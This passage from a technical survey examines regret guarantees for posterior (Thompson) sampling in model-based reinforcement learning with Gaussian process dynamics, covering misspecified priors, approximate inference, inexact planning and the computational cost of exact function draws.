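| Chowdhury and Gopalan | Gaussian process | Constant L, bounded states, very smooth kernel | L·exp(Γ_H)·√(ΓT) |
| Fan and Ming | Gaussian process, linear kernel | Gaussian noise; gap in the proof | H^(3/2)·d·√T |
| Bayrooti and colleagues | Gaussian process, joint with the reward | No noise, bounded states, smooth values | √(TΓ_T) |
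| Flynn and colleagues | Gaussian process | Gaussian noise, known reward, bounded kernel | H√(γ_T T) |

If states were unbounded, the agent could keep visiting ever more distant regions where it had learned nothing about f. With prior variance 1, the information gain would then reach (T/2)·ln(1 + 1/σ²), and any regret bound based on it would grow in proportion to T.

The proof therefore shows that the state almost never moves far from the origin. Each episode starts close to the origin. If the state at some step lies within a radius R, the next state is f(z) plus noise, so its size is at most the maximum of ‖f‖ over a ball of about that radius, plus the size of the noise. The Borell–TIS inequality states that the maximum of a Gaussian process over a region exceeds its expected value by u with probability at most exp(−u²/2v), where v is the largest variance in the region. A version of it holds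 for ‖f‖ as well. The expected maximum grows only like √(log R), because a bounded kernel puts the same limit on f's typical size everywhere, and a larger ball only adds more chances for a rare extreme value.

Each step's limit on the radius thus depends on the previous one only through the square root of a logarithm. For example, suppose the next limit is 10·√(ln R + ln T), with T = 10,000. Starting from a limit of 10, the next three are 34, 35.7 and 35.8, after which the limit barely changes. Flynn and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2/T, every state in the run stays within a radius proportional to √(d log T), where d = d_s + d_a counts state and action coordinates. The bound holds for any algorithm under their prior. An earlier result by Curi and colleagues for an optimistic agent allowed the radius to grow exponentially with T.

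The constant is large, however. With d = 4, prior variance 1 and 2,000 steps, the formula gives a radius of more than 1,000, while each coordinate of f is typically about 1 in size. The argument also works only for bounded kernels. Under a linear kernel, f grows with the state and the radius could become exponentially large, so the new theorem does not cover Fan and Ming's linear case.

### Chaining in place of confidence sets

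The proof still has to bound the error fₖ(z) − f(z) at the inputs the agent visits, and those inputs depend on f. A bound that holds over the whole ball at once avoids the mistake in Fan and Ming's proof. Confidence sets give such a bound, but they introduce an extra factor of √Γ.

Flynn and colleagues instead use the fact that f and fₖ are both Gaussian processes given the data. They cover the ball with a fine grid. At each grid point the error is a random multiple of the posterior standard deviation, and the largest of N such multiples is about √(2 ln N). For T = 2,000, a radius of 1,000 and a grid spacing of 1/T², a four-dimensional grid has about 10³⁸ points, but √(2 ln N) is only about 13.

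The function can still change between grid points. Earlier proofs controlled this by assuming bounded derivatives, which rules out draws from the rougher Matérn kernels. Chaining works under a much weaker assumption, Hölder continuity. It connects a point to its nearest grid point through a series of finer and finer grids and bounds the change at each refinement. A finer grid has more points, which makes an extreme change somewhere more likely, but its steps are shorter. The typical change over a distance δ is at most a constant times δ^(α/2), which shrinks fast enough to keep the sum over all refinements small.

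The remaining term is the sum of posterior standard deviations, which is about √(γ_T T). Updating the model only between episodes adds a lower-order term to the bound instead of multiplying it by exp(Γ_H). Converting errors in f into lost reward with the noise argument contributes the factor H.

### Rates for rough and smooth dynamics

A Matérn kernel has a parameter ν that sets how smooth its functions are. With ν = 1/2 they are continuous but jagged, and as ν increases the kernel approaches the squared exponential. Up to logarithms, Γ_T grows like T^(d/(2ν+d)) over the ball. Since γ_T is at most Γ_T, inserting this into √(γ_T T) gives an exponent of

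½ · (1 + d/(2ν + d)) = (ν + d)/(2ν + d).

The table compares the new rate with the older rate Γ√T for d = 4, for example two state and two action coordinates. It also shows how many times more steps the agent needs to halve the new bound on its average loss per step.

| Kernel | Γ_T | New rate, √(Γ_T T) | Older rate, Γ_T√T | Extra steps to halve the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | T^(4/5) | T^(9/10) | T^(13/10) | 1,024 times |
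| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | T^(4/7) | T^(11/14) | T^(15/14) | 25 times |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | T^(4/9) | T^(13/18) | T^(17/18) | 12 times |
| Squared exponential | Logarithmic | T^(1/2) | T^(1/2) | 4 times |

An agent's total loss is at most proportional to T, so the older rate provides no guarantee for the two roughest kernels. The new rate stays below T for every ν but approaches it in high dimensions. Fan and Ming tested a simulated arm with 17 state and 7 action coordinates, so d = 24. With ν = 5/2, the exponent is 0.91, and at that rate halving the average loss takes about 3,100 times as many steps. The logarithmic factors can also be large. For the squared exponential kernel with d = 4, (ln T)⁴ is about 3,300 after 2,000 steps, more than the number of steps.

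It is not known whether √(γ_T T) is the best possible rate. Flynn and colleagues know of no lower bound on Bayesian regret in this setting, whereas the tabular bounds can be compared with a known minimax rate. When H = 1 and there is no state, the problem becomes a Gaussian process bandit, and the Matérn rate equals the best known upper bound up to logarithms. For bandits with a single action coordinate, Scarlett proved in 2018 that Bayesian regret lies between √T and √(T log T), up to constants, even for kernels whose information gain grows faster than a logarithm. The rate √(γ_T T) is therefore too high in at least some one-dimensional problems. This may not hold in higher dimensions, since Bayesian regret for linear bandits grows like log T with one coordinate and like √T with more.

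### A navigation experiment

Flynn and colleagues tested the rates on a task with two state and two action coordinates. The known reward encourages the agent to reach a goal while avoiding a circular obstacle in the middle and the outer boundary. They used four priors, the squared exponential kernel and the three Matérn kernels in the table, each with prior variance 1, length scale 0.5 and noise variance 10⁻⁶. For each prior they ran 20 random seeds, each with a true environment drawn from that prior and 100 episodes of 20 steps.

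Regret grew more slowly than T under all four priors, and smoother priors gave lower regret. To check the growth rates, Flynn and colleagues plotted regret against steps on logarithmic axes and drew lines with the theoretical slopes of 1/2, 9/10, 11/14 and 13/18, fitting only the height of each line. The curves followed the lines closely, but the paper did not report slopes estimated from the data. The run was too short to separate neighbouring rates well, since between step 20 and step 2,000, growth at slopes of 11/14 and 13/18 differs by a factor of only 1.34. In separate runs with horizons H of 20, 40, 80 and 160 steps, regret grew roughly in proportion to H, as the theorem predicts.

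The bound is too large to limit regret in these runs. With σ = 0.001, one of its lower-order terms alone exceeds a million times the largest possible reward per step, while the agent can lose at most 4,000 times that reward in 2,000 steps. The experiment also departs from the theorem's setting because its prior describes the change in the state instead of the next state, and its planner works only inside the boundary. The runs therefore do not test the argument about unbounded states.

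Even in this small problem, the agent sampled from an approximation to the Gaussian process. The approximation used 1,000 random features, which give a linear model with 1,000 unknown weights per state coordinate, and the true environments came from the same approximation. Flynn and colleagues planned by running value iteration on a grid of states and actions, so the policies were only approximately optimal for each sampled function.

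## What the guarantees assume: the prior, the draw and the plan

In the navigation experiment, Flynn and colleagues drew every true environment from the agent's own prior. The Bayesian regret theorems require this, along with two conditions on what the agent computes:

1. The true environment M* is a random draw from the agent's prior.
2. In each episode, the agent draws Mₖ from the exact posterior.
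3. The planner returns a policy πₖ that is optimal for Mₖ.

The proof for finite state spaces starts from the equality E[J(M*, π*) | Dₖ₋₁] = E[J(Mₖ, πₖ) | Dₖ₋₁], which requires the assumptions about the prior, the draw and the plan to hold. The proofs for continuous states also rely on this equality. If any of the assumptions fails, the two sides can differ in every episode, and a difference that never shrinks can add regret in proportion to the number of episodes K.

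### A prior that nearly excludes the truth

Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action that gives a reward of 0.6 and a risky one that gives a reward of 1 with unknown probability p, whose true value is 0.9. With a uniform prior, the agent takes 2.5 episodes on average to try the risky action. With a Beta(1, 9) prior, which is what a uniform prior becomes after eight failures, the probability that p exceeds 0.6 is 0.4⁹, or about 0.00026. The first try then takes about 3,800 episodes on average, and the agent loses about 1,100 in expected reward while it waits. One success raises the probability only to 0.0017, so the second try takes about another 600 episodes on average. If the prior gave no probability to values above 0.6, the agent would always take the safe action and lose 0.3 in expected reward per episode.

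In ordinary prediction, more data usually correct a bad prior. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) explains why this can fail when the agent chooses its own data. If the prior leads the agent to wrongly rule out an action, the agent never takes that action and so never collects the data that could correct the mistake.

The Bayesian regret bound still holds for the Beta(1, 9) agent, but it averages over environments drawn from Beta(1, 9), and only one draw in a billion has p above 0.9. In general, an agent with a Bayesian regret of B can have a regret of B/q in an environment whose prior probability is q.

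*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2021) has an example with N candidate models and two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 0.5 in every model. Action 2 gives 1 in model 1 and 0.4j/N in every other model j, so it is the better action only in model 1. The prior is uniform and model 1 is true. A Thompson sampling agent takes action 2 only when it draws model 1, and until then it learns nothing, because action 1 has the same reward in every model. Its expected regret over T episodes is therefore at least 0.5T(1 − 1/N)ᵀ, or about 184 for N = T = 1,000.

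If rewards are noiseless, one try of action 2 identifies the model, and the expected regret is 316 out of a possible 500. The average over all 1,000 models is only about 0.5, because the agent makes at most one mistake in each of the other 999.

With learned dynamics, the prior is largely a choice of kernel. Suppose an action can be any number from 0 to 2, and many trials have shown that the ends are worth 0.5 and 1. If the true function has a squared exponential kernel with length scale 0.5, there is a 21% chance that the middle action is better than both ends. An agent that assumes a length scale of 5 estimates the middle at 0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.03. A value above 1 is then more than eight standard deviations away, so the agent's draws will almost never contain a peak there. More trials at the ends will not widen this standard deviation, whatever they return, because the posterior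 variance depends only on where the agent has looked.

Small errors in the prior matter less over short periods. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compare an agent that has the right prior with one whose prior is a total variation distance ε away. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Over T decisions, the agents' expected total rewards differ by at most 2T²εB, where B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two actions. With ε = 0.01 and B = 1, this bound is 2 for ten decisions and 50 for fifty decisions, where 50 is the most the agent could lose with any prior. For the worst priors, the T² factor cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

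Over very long periods, a prior with a "grain of truth", which gives the true environment some small probability, is often enough. The Beta(1, 9) agent does eventually learn. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) notes that the standard worst-case bounds for Thompson sampling assume diffuse priors, which make the agent explore every action enough.

Thompson sampling recovers from a wrong prior more slowly than necessary. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) shows that the minimum exploration needed to overcome a confidently wrong prior grows only logarithmically with the prior's confidence. In Zhang's example, an agent that deliberately tested action 2 once would find the answer, while Thompson sampling takes about N episodes to get the right draw. The 2026 paper also found that an informative prior cut Thompson sampling's regret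 by a factor of 1.8 in a drug-dosing problem.

Getting the shape of the prior wrong does little harm as long as the prior still gives reasonable probability to environments like the true one. In the simulations of *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026), regret grew at the same rate under Gaussian, t, exponential and beta priors, though it varied more early on under the skewed and heavy-tailed ones.

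### When every candidate model is wrong

A prior can also fail by containing no correct model. Dynamics with contact, such as a foot striking the ground, change abruptly, so a prior over smooth functions excludes them. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, worked out what Thompson sampling does in the smallest such problem, which has two actions and two wrong models. Each observation changes the log-odds of model A against model B. If rewards have Gaussian noise of variance 1, the average change after taking action i is

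Δᵢ = (Aᵢ − Bᵢ) · (gᵢ − (Aᵢ + Bᵢ)/2),

where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the average rewards that the two models predict and gᵢ is the true one. A positive Δᵢ means that A's prediction is closer to the truth.

Suppose model A predicts a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, and model B predicts the reverse. The agent takes action 1 when it draws A and action 2 when it draws B. The table shows three possible truths.

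| Regime | True rewards | Δ₁ | Δ₂ | Long-run behaviour | Average loss per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 | Settles on A or B, depending on early luck | 0 or 0.3 |
| Uniform dominance | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Settles on A | 0 |
| Self-defeating | 0.4 and 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.4 | Switches between A and B forever | 0.06 |

In the self-confirming case, each action produces evidence for the model that recommends it. If early noise favours B, the agent takes action 2 more often, and the data from action 2 favour B further. In the self-defeating case, each action produces evidence against the model that recommends it. The agent ends up taking action 1 in 80% of episodes, the share at which the average changes cancel (0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0). It keeps switching between the two actions no matter how much data it collects.

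Dai and colleagues list the average regret under uniform dominance as zero, which is right when the surviving model predicts the higher reward for the better action. But a model can be more accurate than its rival for both actions and still predict the higher reward for the worse one. Suppose B predicts 0.6 and 0.8 instead, and the true rewards are 0.7 and 0.5. B is closer than A for both actions, so the agent settles on B, takes action 2 and loses 0.2 in every episode.

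One application is a firm that learns about demand while setting prices. Suppose true demand is 15 − 2p at price p, and the firm considers a high-demand model, 12 − p, and a low-demand model, 8 − p. Both understate how strongly customers react to price. Revenue is highest at a price of 6 under the high-demand model and at 4 under the low-demand model. At a price of 6, demand averages 3, which is closer to the low-demand model's prediction of 2 than to the high-demand model's 6. At 4, demand averages 7, which is closer to the high-demand model's 8 than to the low-demand model's 4. Sales at each price therefore favor the model under which the other price is best, so the firm charges each price half the time. Its average revenue is 23 per period, although always charging 4 would earn 28.

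Dai and colleagues extended the analysis to any finite number of models. They expect that as the set grows, the posterior will less often keep switching among all the models forever and more often settle on one model or a small group. That would remove the fluctuation, but the regret could remain.

### Tilting the posterior towards high values

Zhang's remedy for a prior that gives too little weight to a good environment is to favour models that predict high rewards. "Feel-good" Thompson sampling multiplies the weight of each model θ by an extra factor after every episode:

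weight(θ) ∝ p₀(θ) · exp( −η Σ (f(θ, a) − r)² ) · exp( λ Σ min(b, f(θ)) )

Here p₀ is the prior, and both sums run over past episodes. The first exponential measures how well the model's predicted reward f(θ, a) fits the observed reward r. The second is the tilt, in which f(θ) is the predicted reward of the model's best action, b is a cap and λ sets its strength. With λ = 0, this is ordinary Thompson sampling.

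In the example with 1,000 models, the best reward is 1 under model 1 and 0.5 under the others. Each episode in which the agent takes action 1 therefore multiplies model 1's weight by e^(λ/2) relative to the rest. With λ = 1/√T, about 0.032, the agent first tries action 2 after about 150 episodes on average, having lost about 75 in reward.

The tilt keeps growing, which hurts performance in environments where the optimistic model is wrong. With η = 1, for instance, one try of an action whose actual reward is 0.2 divides model 1's weight by e^0.64. About 40 episodes of tilt restore that weight, so the agent retests the action about once every 40 episodes. Zhang notes that a λ that starts large and decays would do better in the example, but did not analyse this in general.

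Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Model-based RL with Optimistic Posterior Sampling*, applied the same idea to whole environment models. If every episode starts in state s₀, their posterior at episode k is

pₖ(M) ∝ p₀(M) · exp( Σ [ η′ ln P_M(s′ | s, a) − η (r_M(s, a) − r)² ] ) · exp( λ (k − 1) V_M(s₀) ),

where the sum runs over recorded transitions and V_M(s₀) is the return of the optimal policy in model M. They set η = η′ = 1/6, so each observed transition counts one-sixth as much as it would under Bayes' rule.

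The resulting bound holds in each environment of the class, so it limits worst-case regret rather than average regret. It depends on the prior through ω, which is roughly the negative logarithm of the prior probability of models close to the truth. For a uniform prior over 1,000 models, ω is at most 6.9. If that probability is only one in a billion, ω is about 20.7. The bound contains the terms ω/λ + 2λK, whose sum is 2√(2ωK) with the best λ, so reducing the probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion makes the sum only 1.7 times as large. For dynamics that are linear in d known features, with d_s state coordinates, Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and a total reward of at most 1 per episode, the worst-case regret is of order Hd√(d_s K)/σ, up to logarithms.

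The theorem still requires the model class to contain the true model. Agarwal and Zhang say that a version of the bound holds without this condition, but they leave the size of the extra error to future work. The tilt therefore corrects for a badly weighted prior, but the problems that Dai and colleagues describe remain.

The tilt also makes sampling harder. The optimal value V_M(s₀) is a complicated function of f, so a tilted Gaussian process posterior is no longer Gaussian. The agent must sample from it approximately, for example with a Markov chain that proposes many models and accepts some. Zhang observes that this may make little difference in complex problems that already need such methods. But in model-based reinforcement learning, computing a proposed model's weight also requires finding its optimal value, so a chain of 10,000 proposals must solve 10,000 planning problems per episode,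 while ordinary posterior sampling solves one. Agarwal and Zhang report no experiments.

### An inexact draw

Agents with large models usually draw from an approximate posterior Qₖ instead of the exact posterior Πₖ. If returns lie between 0 and H, a total variation distance of δ between the two can change the expected optimal value of the sampled model by up to Hδ per episode. In the tabular example with H = 10 and a million episodes, a constant δ of 0.01 can add as much as 100,000 to the regret, more than the rate of 89,000 for an exact draw. For this argument to give regret that grows like √K, δ would have to shrink like 1/√K.

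This is only an upper limit on the damage. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, proved that a small constant error can really cause regret that grows linearly with time. They studied bandits and measured the error with the α-divergence:

D_α(Π, Q) = (1 − ∫ Π^α Q^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α))

The parameter α determines which errors in the approximation Q add most to its divergence from the posterior Π. As α approaches 1, the divergence becomes ∫ Π ln(Π/Q), which is large when Q gives too little probability to values that are likely under Π. As α approaches 0, it becomes ∫ Q ln(Q/Π), which is large when Q gives probability to values that are nearly impossible under Π. Variational inference, a common way to approximate posteriors, minimises this second form.

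For any α above 0, the agent can explore too much forever. Suppose the exact posterior puts almost all its probability on arm 1 being best, but the approximation always gives arm 2 a 5% chance. The divergence at α = 1 is only ln(1/0.95), about 0.05. If arm 2's mean reward is 0.1 lower, the agent loses 0.005 per step on average, or 5,000 over a million steps. The result requires only that the prior give arm 2 some chance of being best.

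For any α below 1, the agent can explore too little. Suppose arm 1 is better, but the posterior gives arm 2 a 90% chance of being best and the approximation always picks arm 2. The divergence at α = 0 is then ln(1/0.9), about 0.1. Suppose also that, under the prior, the value of arm 2 is independent of the difference between the arms, as when arm 2 is an old treatment and arm 1 is a new one whose advantage is unrelated to how well the old one works. Trying arm 2 then provides no information about which arm is better, so the posterior probability stays at 90%, the divergence stays at about 0.1 and the agent never tries arm 1.

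Phan and colleagues designed these approximations to be harmful, and they do not claim that every approximation with the same error is harmful. In simulations, they found that ordinary ones can also do badly. On a problem with two arms, multiplying the posterior's standard deviations by either 4.5 or 0.3 raised regret over 100 steps.

For α ≤ 0, they also propose picking an arm uniformly at random with a probability pₜ that shrinks to zero but has an infinite sum over time. With pₜ = 1/t, this means about 14 random choices in a million steps. The random choices make the exact posterior concentrate on the best arm, and because the divergence is bounded, the approximation must concentrate there too. For example, if the posterior gives the wrong arms a probability of one in a million and the divergence at α = 0 is at most 1, the approximation can give them at most about 9.5%. If the posterior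 gives them one in a trillion, the limit is about 4%. Regret per step therefore falls to zero even if the permitted error is large, though possibly very slowly.

The proof covers independent Gaussian priors with Gaussian rewards, and a family of bounded priors that can make the arms dependent. In simulations with 50 arms, random choices lowered the regret of variational inference and of an ensemble of five models. They did not help the agent with the inflated standard deviations, which already had good enough data but chose arms badly. For α above 0, random choices do not fix the problem in the worst case, because the approximation can keep 5% of its probability on the wrong arm even after the posterior is certain.

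Random choices are a weaker remedy when the dynamics are learned than in a bandit. Pulling a random arm tests that arm directly, but in the corridor with unknown controls, random button presses reach the reward in only one episode in 1,024.

Later work on bandits found conditions under which approximate Thompson sampling keeps its usual regret rate. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024), in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, proved that it does so, with a larger constant, if two different α-divergences both stay bounded, and that bounding only one is not enough. Other researchers preserved the rate with a Markov chain method whose error shrinks as data accumulate. A bandit is a special case of reinforcement learning, so the failures also apply to learned dynamics, but the positive results need new proofs there. The approximations used for neural networks,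 covered in a later section, seldom come with a bound on either kind of error.

### An inexact plan

An ε-optimal planner returns a policy whose return in the sampled model is at most ε below the best possible. This shortfall adds to the regret, since E[J(Mₖ, πₖ)] can now be up to ε lower than E[J(M*, π*)]. Chowdhury and Gopalan allow a shortfall of up to √(H/k) in episode k, so the total is at most 2√(HK) = 2√T, which grows no faster than the rest of the bound. With H = 10, the allowed shortfall is 3.2 in the first episode, 0.1 in episode 1,000 and 0.003 in episode 1,000,000. These add up to about 6,300 over a million episodes, while a constant shortfall of 0.1 would add up to 100,000.

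In a finite table, the planner can meet any schedule of limits on planning error because dynamic programming gives an exact result. This takes about HS²A multiplications, or 16,000 for 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps.

There is no comparable procedure for a sampled nonlinear function over continuous states. Flynn and colleagues could place a grid over their two state coordinates, but ten grid points for each of the 17 coordinates of a simulated arm would give 10¹⁷ points. Planners for such problems search locally, either by improving a policy with gradients or by sampling action sequences and keeping the best. They don't guarantee how far the resulting policy is from optimal, so the agent cannot check whether the policy meets the schedule. Chowdhury and Gopalan describe designing suitable planners for continuous spaces as an active area of research.

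A planning failure can do more harm than losing reward in one episode, because a posterior sampling agent explores only by following the sampled model's optimal policy. Suppose a planner tests 1,000 random sequences of ten button presses in a sampled model of the corridor. It has a 62% chance of finding the one sequence that reaches the reward. If the reward is 20 steps away, the chance is 0.1%. The sampled model still contains a reward worth investigating, but the planner rarely finds it, so the agent behaves as though the reward were not there. A gradient method has the same difficulty when the sampled model predicts no reward near the current policy.

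A planner can also err by choosing policies that look better than they are. Any draw has quirks in regions without data, such as a patch of floor with almost no friction, and an optimal policy for that draw will exploit them. This is intended if the draw is exact, because the regret proof accounts for it and visiting the region yields data that remove the quirk. It becomes a problem when the quirk comes from the approximation instead of the posterior. A planner that searches widely will tend to find such errors, and new data may not remove them if the approximation produces them again in the next draw.

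Noise in the simulation causes a similar error. If a planner compares 1,000 equally good policies using return estimates with a standard deviation of 0.1, it will choose one by luck, and that policy's estimate will be about 0.32 too high on average. Reusing the same simulated noise for every policy makes the comparison fairer, but the planner may still choose a policy that suits only that noise. Cutting the overestimate to 0.03 requires averaging over 100 times as many simulated episodes.

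## Why drawing a function from a Gaussian process posterior is expensive

The regret theorems assume that the agent draws its model from the exact posterior, and the computation this takes depends on the prior. The draw takes a fraction of a second for a finite table or a model that is linear in fixed features. For a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel, an exact draw takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ operations when the planner compares 1,000 plans of 200 steps.

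### Two cheap draws

With independent Dirichlet priors, the agent samples a row of transition probabilities by drawing one gamma-distributed number for each possible next state, using that state's count as the shape parameter. It then divides each number by their sum. If the counts are 5, 3 and 2, the gamma draws might be 4.1, 3.6 and 1.3, which give probabilities of 0.46, 0.40 and 0.14. A table with 20 states and 4 actions takes 1,600 gamma draws, which specify the dynamics for every state and action.

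A continuous state space also allows a cheap draw if f is a weighted sum of ℓ features that the designer fixes in advance:

f(z) = w₁φ₁(z) + … + w_ℓ φ_ℓ(z)

Here z is a state-action pair, and the only unknowns are the weights w. Suppose their prior is independent and standard normal, and let Φ be the matrix with a row of feature values for each recorded transition. Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors*, give the posterior:

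w ~ N( (ΦᵀΦ + σ²I)⁻¹ Φᵀy, σ²(ΦᵀΦ + σ²I)⁻¹ )

For example, let the distance a toy car travels be w times its motor command z, with noise variance 0.1. After one recorded distance of 0.5 at z = 1, the posterior for w has mean 0.5/1.1, about 0.45, and variance 0.1/1.1, about 0.09. If the agent draws w = 0.6, it has a complete function, f(z) = 0.6z. The planner can evaluate it at 0.5, then at 0.9, then at 0.5 again, and gets 0.3, 0.54 and 0.3. With 1,000 features instead of one, the agent factors one 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, which takes about 3 × 10⁸ operations. Each evaluation then takes about 1,000 multiplications plus the work of computing the features, no matter how many evaluations came before.

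A linear model with a fixed set of features can represent only combinations of those features. As Hewing and colleagues explain, a Gaussian process is also a linear model, but it may have infinitely many features. A linear kernel on a single input needs just one feature, so drawing one weight gives an exact draw of the function. The squared exponential kernel needs infinitely many, and a computer cannot draw infinitely many weights.

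### The exact recipe at chosen inputs

A computer can still draw the function's values at a finite set of inputs, because those values are jointly Gaussian. Do, Ajenifuja and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Gaussian Processes*, describe the standard method:

1. Choose N inputs and compute the posterior mean m (a list of N numbers) and the N × N posterior covariance matrix Σ.
2. Find a lower triangular matrix L with LLᵀ = Σ, which is a matrix square root called the Cholesky factor.
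3. Draw a list e of N independent standard normal numbers.
4. Return f = m + Le.

Le has the right distribution because its covariance is L·I·Lᵀ = Σ. For two inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the rows of L are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.44). If e = (1.2, −0.5), the function values are 1.2 and 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.86. The second value stays close to the first even though the second random number is negative.

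Step 2 takes about N³/3 operations, so doubling the number of inputs multiplies the work by eight. Further draws at the same inputs can reuse L and take only about N² operations each. This helps when each state coordinate has its own Gaussian process with the same kernel and noise, because they can all use the same L.

The recipe works well when the agent can list the inputs in advance. In a bandit problem with 1,000 possible actions, the covariance matrix takes 8 megabytes and step 2 takes about 3 × 10⁸ operations. For dynamics, the agent could cover the state-action space with a grid and interpolate between its points. Ten points along each of four coordinates make 10,000 inputs, which a single computer can handle. With six coordinates, the same spacing makes a million inputs, and the matrix takes 8 terabytes.

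### Drawing the function along a trajectory

Most points on a grid go unused, because the planner needs f only where its simulated trajectories go. But the agent cannot list those inputs beforehand, because it must draw the value of f at one state to find the next. *Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes the same difficulty in optimisation with posterior samples, where the conventional method repeats the whole sampling procedure for each new set of inputs.

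Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the exact solution, which draws each value conditional on all the values drawn before it. To simulate a policy π, the agent starts with the recorded transitions, an empty list of imagined values and the state s₀, and then repeats these steps:

1. Form the next input zₕ = (sₕ, π(sₕ)).
2. Compute the mean and variance of f(zₕ) given the recorded transitions and every imagined value on the list.
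3. Draw f(zₕ) from the Gaussian with that mean and variance.
4. Add the pair zₕ, f(zₕ) to the list.
5. Draw fresh noise ωₕ, set sₕ₊₁ = f(zₕ) + ωₕ, and return to step 1 until the episode ends.

Step 2 uses the ordinary posterior formulas with a larger matrix. The agent adds the noise variance σ² to the diagonal entries for the recorded transitions but not to those for the imagined values, because the imagined values are exact values of the sampled function. They provide no evidence about the real environment, so the agent deletes them when it draws a new function for the next episode.

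Suppose the next state depends only on z, the sum of the state and the action. There are no recorded transitions and no noise, and f has mean 0, variance 1 and a squared exponential kernel with length scale 1. The state starts at 0 and every action is 0, so each state is also the next input. The table shows one trajectory, generated with the random numbers 0.5, 1 and 0.

| Step | Input | Mean given earlier draws | Standard deviation | Value drawn |
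|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 1.05 | 0.23 | 1.05 |

Conditioning on each draw reduces the uncertainty in the next one. If the trajectory returned to exactly 0.50, the standard deviation there would be 0 and the value would again be 0.91, because a function has only one value at each input.

The order of the draws does not affect the distribution, so drawing them one at a time is as exact as drawing at N inputs known in advance. It also takes about as much computation, because, as Hewing and colleagues point out, each step only adds a row to the Cholesky factor, and a whole trajectory amounts to one full factorisation. However, the memory and time needed per step keep growing. *Prediction with Approximated Gaussian Process Dynamical Models* also notes that when the agent draws f piece by piece, the next state depends on all earlier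 states instead of only the current one, and most of the standard tools for proving that a controlled system is stable do not apply.

### One function for every candidate plan

Hewing and colleagues checked faster methods against exact simulation, using 20,000 simulated trajectories in each of their examples. Each trajectory had its own list of imagined values, so it followed its own function. This is a correct way to measure how uncertain the outcome of a single plan is, and the computation is manageable, at about 2.7 million operations for a 200-step trajectory, excluding the work of conditioning on recorded data.

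A Thompson sampling agent needs to evaluate all the plans it compares on the same function. In the corridor with unknown controls, either pressing A ten times reaches the reward or pressing B ten times does, but not both. If the planner drew a separate function for each plan, both plans would appear to succeed with probability 1/4 and both would appear to fail with probability 1/4. Differences between the plans' scores would then come partly from differences between the draws.

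Plans can still face different dynamics when they all use the same random numbers. Hewing and colleagues suggest drawing the standard normal numbers before planning, so that the planner can improve its plan with gradients. In the example above, the plan with actions of 0 reaches the input 0.50 at its second step and gets the value 0.91. A plan whose first action is 0.5 reaches the same input at its first step, where the same random numbers give it the value 0.50.

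The agent must keep one list of imagined values for all candidates. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), evaluating K candidates over N steps takes KN model transitions. With 1,000 candidates and 200 steps, there are 200,000 inputs. Their covariance matrix has 4 × 10¹⁰ entries, which take 320 gigabytes at 8 bytes each, or 160 gigabytes if only one of the matrix's two identical halves is stored. Factoring the matrix takes 200,000³/3, or about 2.7 × 10¹⁵, operations.

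| Simulation | Inputs per function | Covariance matrix | Operations to factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trajectory of 200 steps | 200 | 320 kilobytes | 2.7 × 10⁶ |
| 1,000 trajectories, each with its own function | 200 | 320 kilobytes each | 2.7 × 10⁹ in total |
| 1,000 trajectories that share one function | 200,000 | 320 gigabytes | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| The same after five rounds of new candidates | 1,000,000 | 8 terabytes | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ |

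Sharing one function among 1,000 candidates multiplies the work by 1,000², or a million. At a trillion operations per second, the shared draw takes about 44 minutes. A planner such as the one in PETS then keeps the best candidates, generates new ones near them and simulates again. Five rounds with the same function take almost four days. The agent cannot save memory by deleting the values of rejected plans, because a later plan that passed near the same states would be simulated with a different function.

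Sharing one draw across candidate plans also removes much of the benefit of parallel hardware. An ordinary simulator can run all the candidates at once because they do not depend on one another, and the robotics text calls this the main source of parallelism. With an exact draw, plans that pass close to the same state must get similar dynamics there, so their calculations depend on each other. The agent can still draw the h-th step of all 1,000 candidates as one block, but each block must condition on every earlier one.

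These figures leave out the recorded transitions. Two thousand of them would add only about 3% to the 2.7 × 10¹⁵ operations, but an agent that has practised for 1,000 episodes of 200 steps has as many recorded transitions as imagined ones. Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022) note in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes* that exact inference takes a prohibitive amount of computation for large datasets, even without sampling.

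A planner that improves a single policy by gradients simulates fewer trajectories at a time, but each update to the policy adds a new trajectory. A thousand updates with one 200-step simulation each produce the same 200,000 inputs.

### What independent draws lose

The usual shortcut is to redraw f at every step using only the posterior mean and variance at each input, as PILCO in effect does. This treats the values at different steps as independent, which avoids factoring a large matrix.

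Drawing the value of f independently at each input gives values that do not belong to one function. With a squared exponential kernel of variance 1, the values of a single function at two inputs a tenth of a length scale apart typically differ by about 0.1. Independent draws at those inputs typically differ by 1.4, as do two independent draws at the same input. A Thompson sampling agent that used independent draws would have no single sampled model to plan with.

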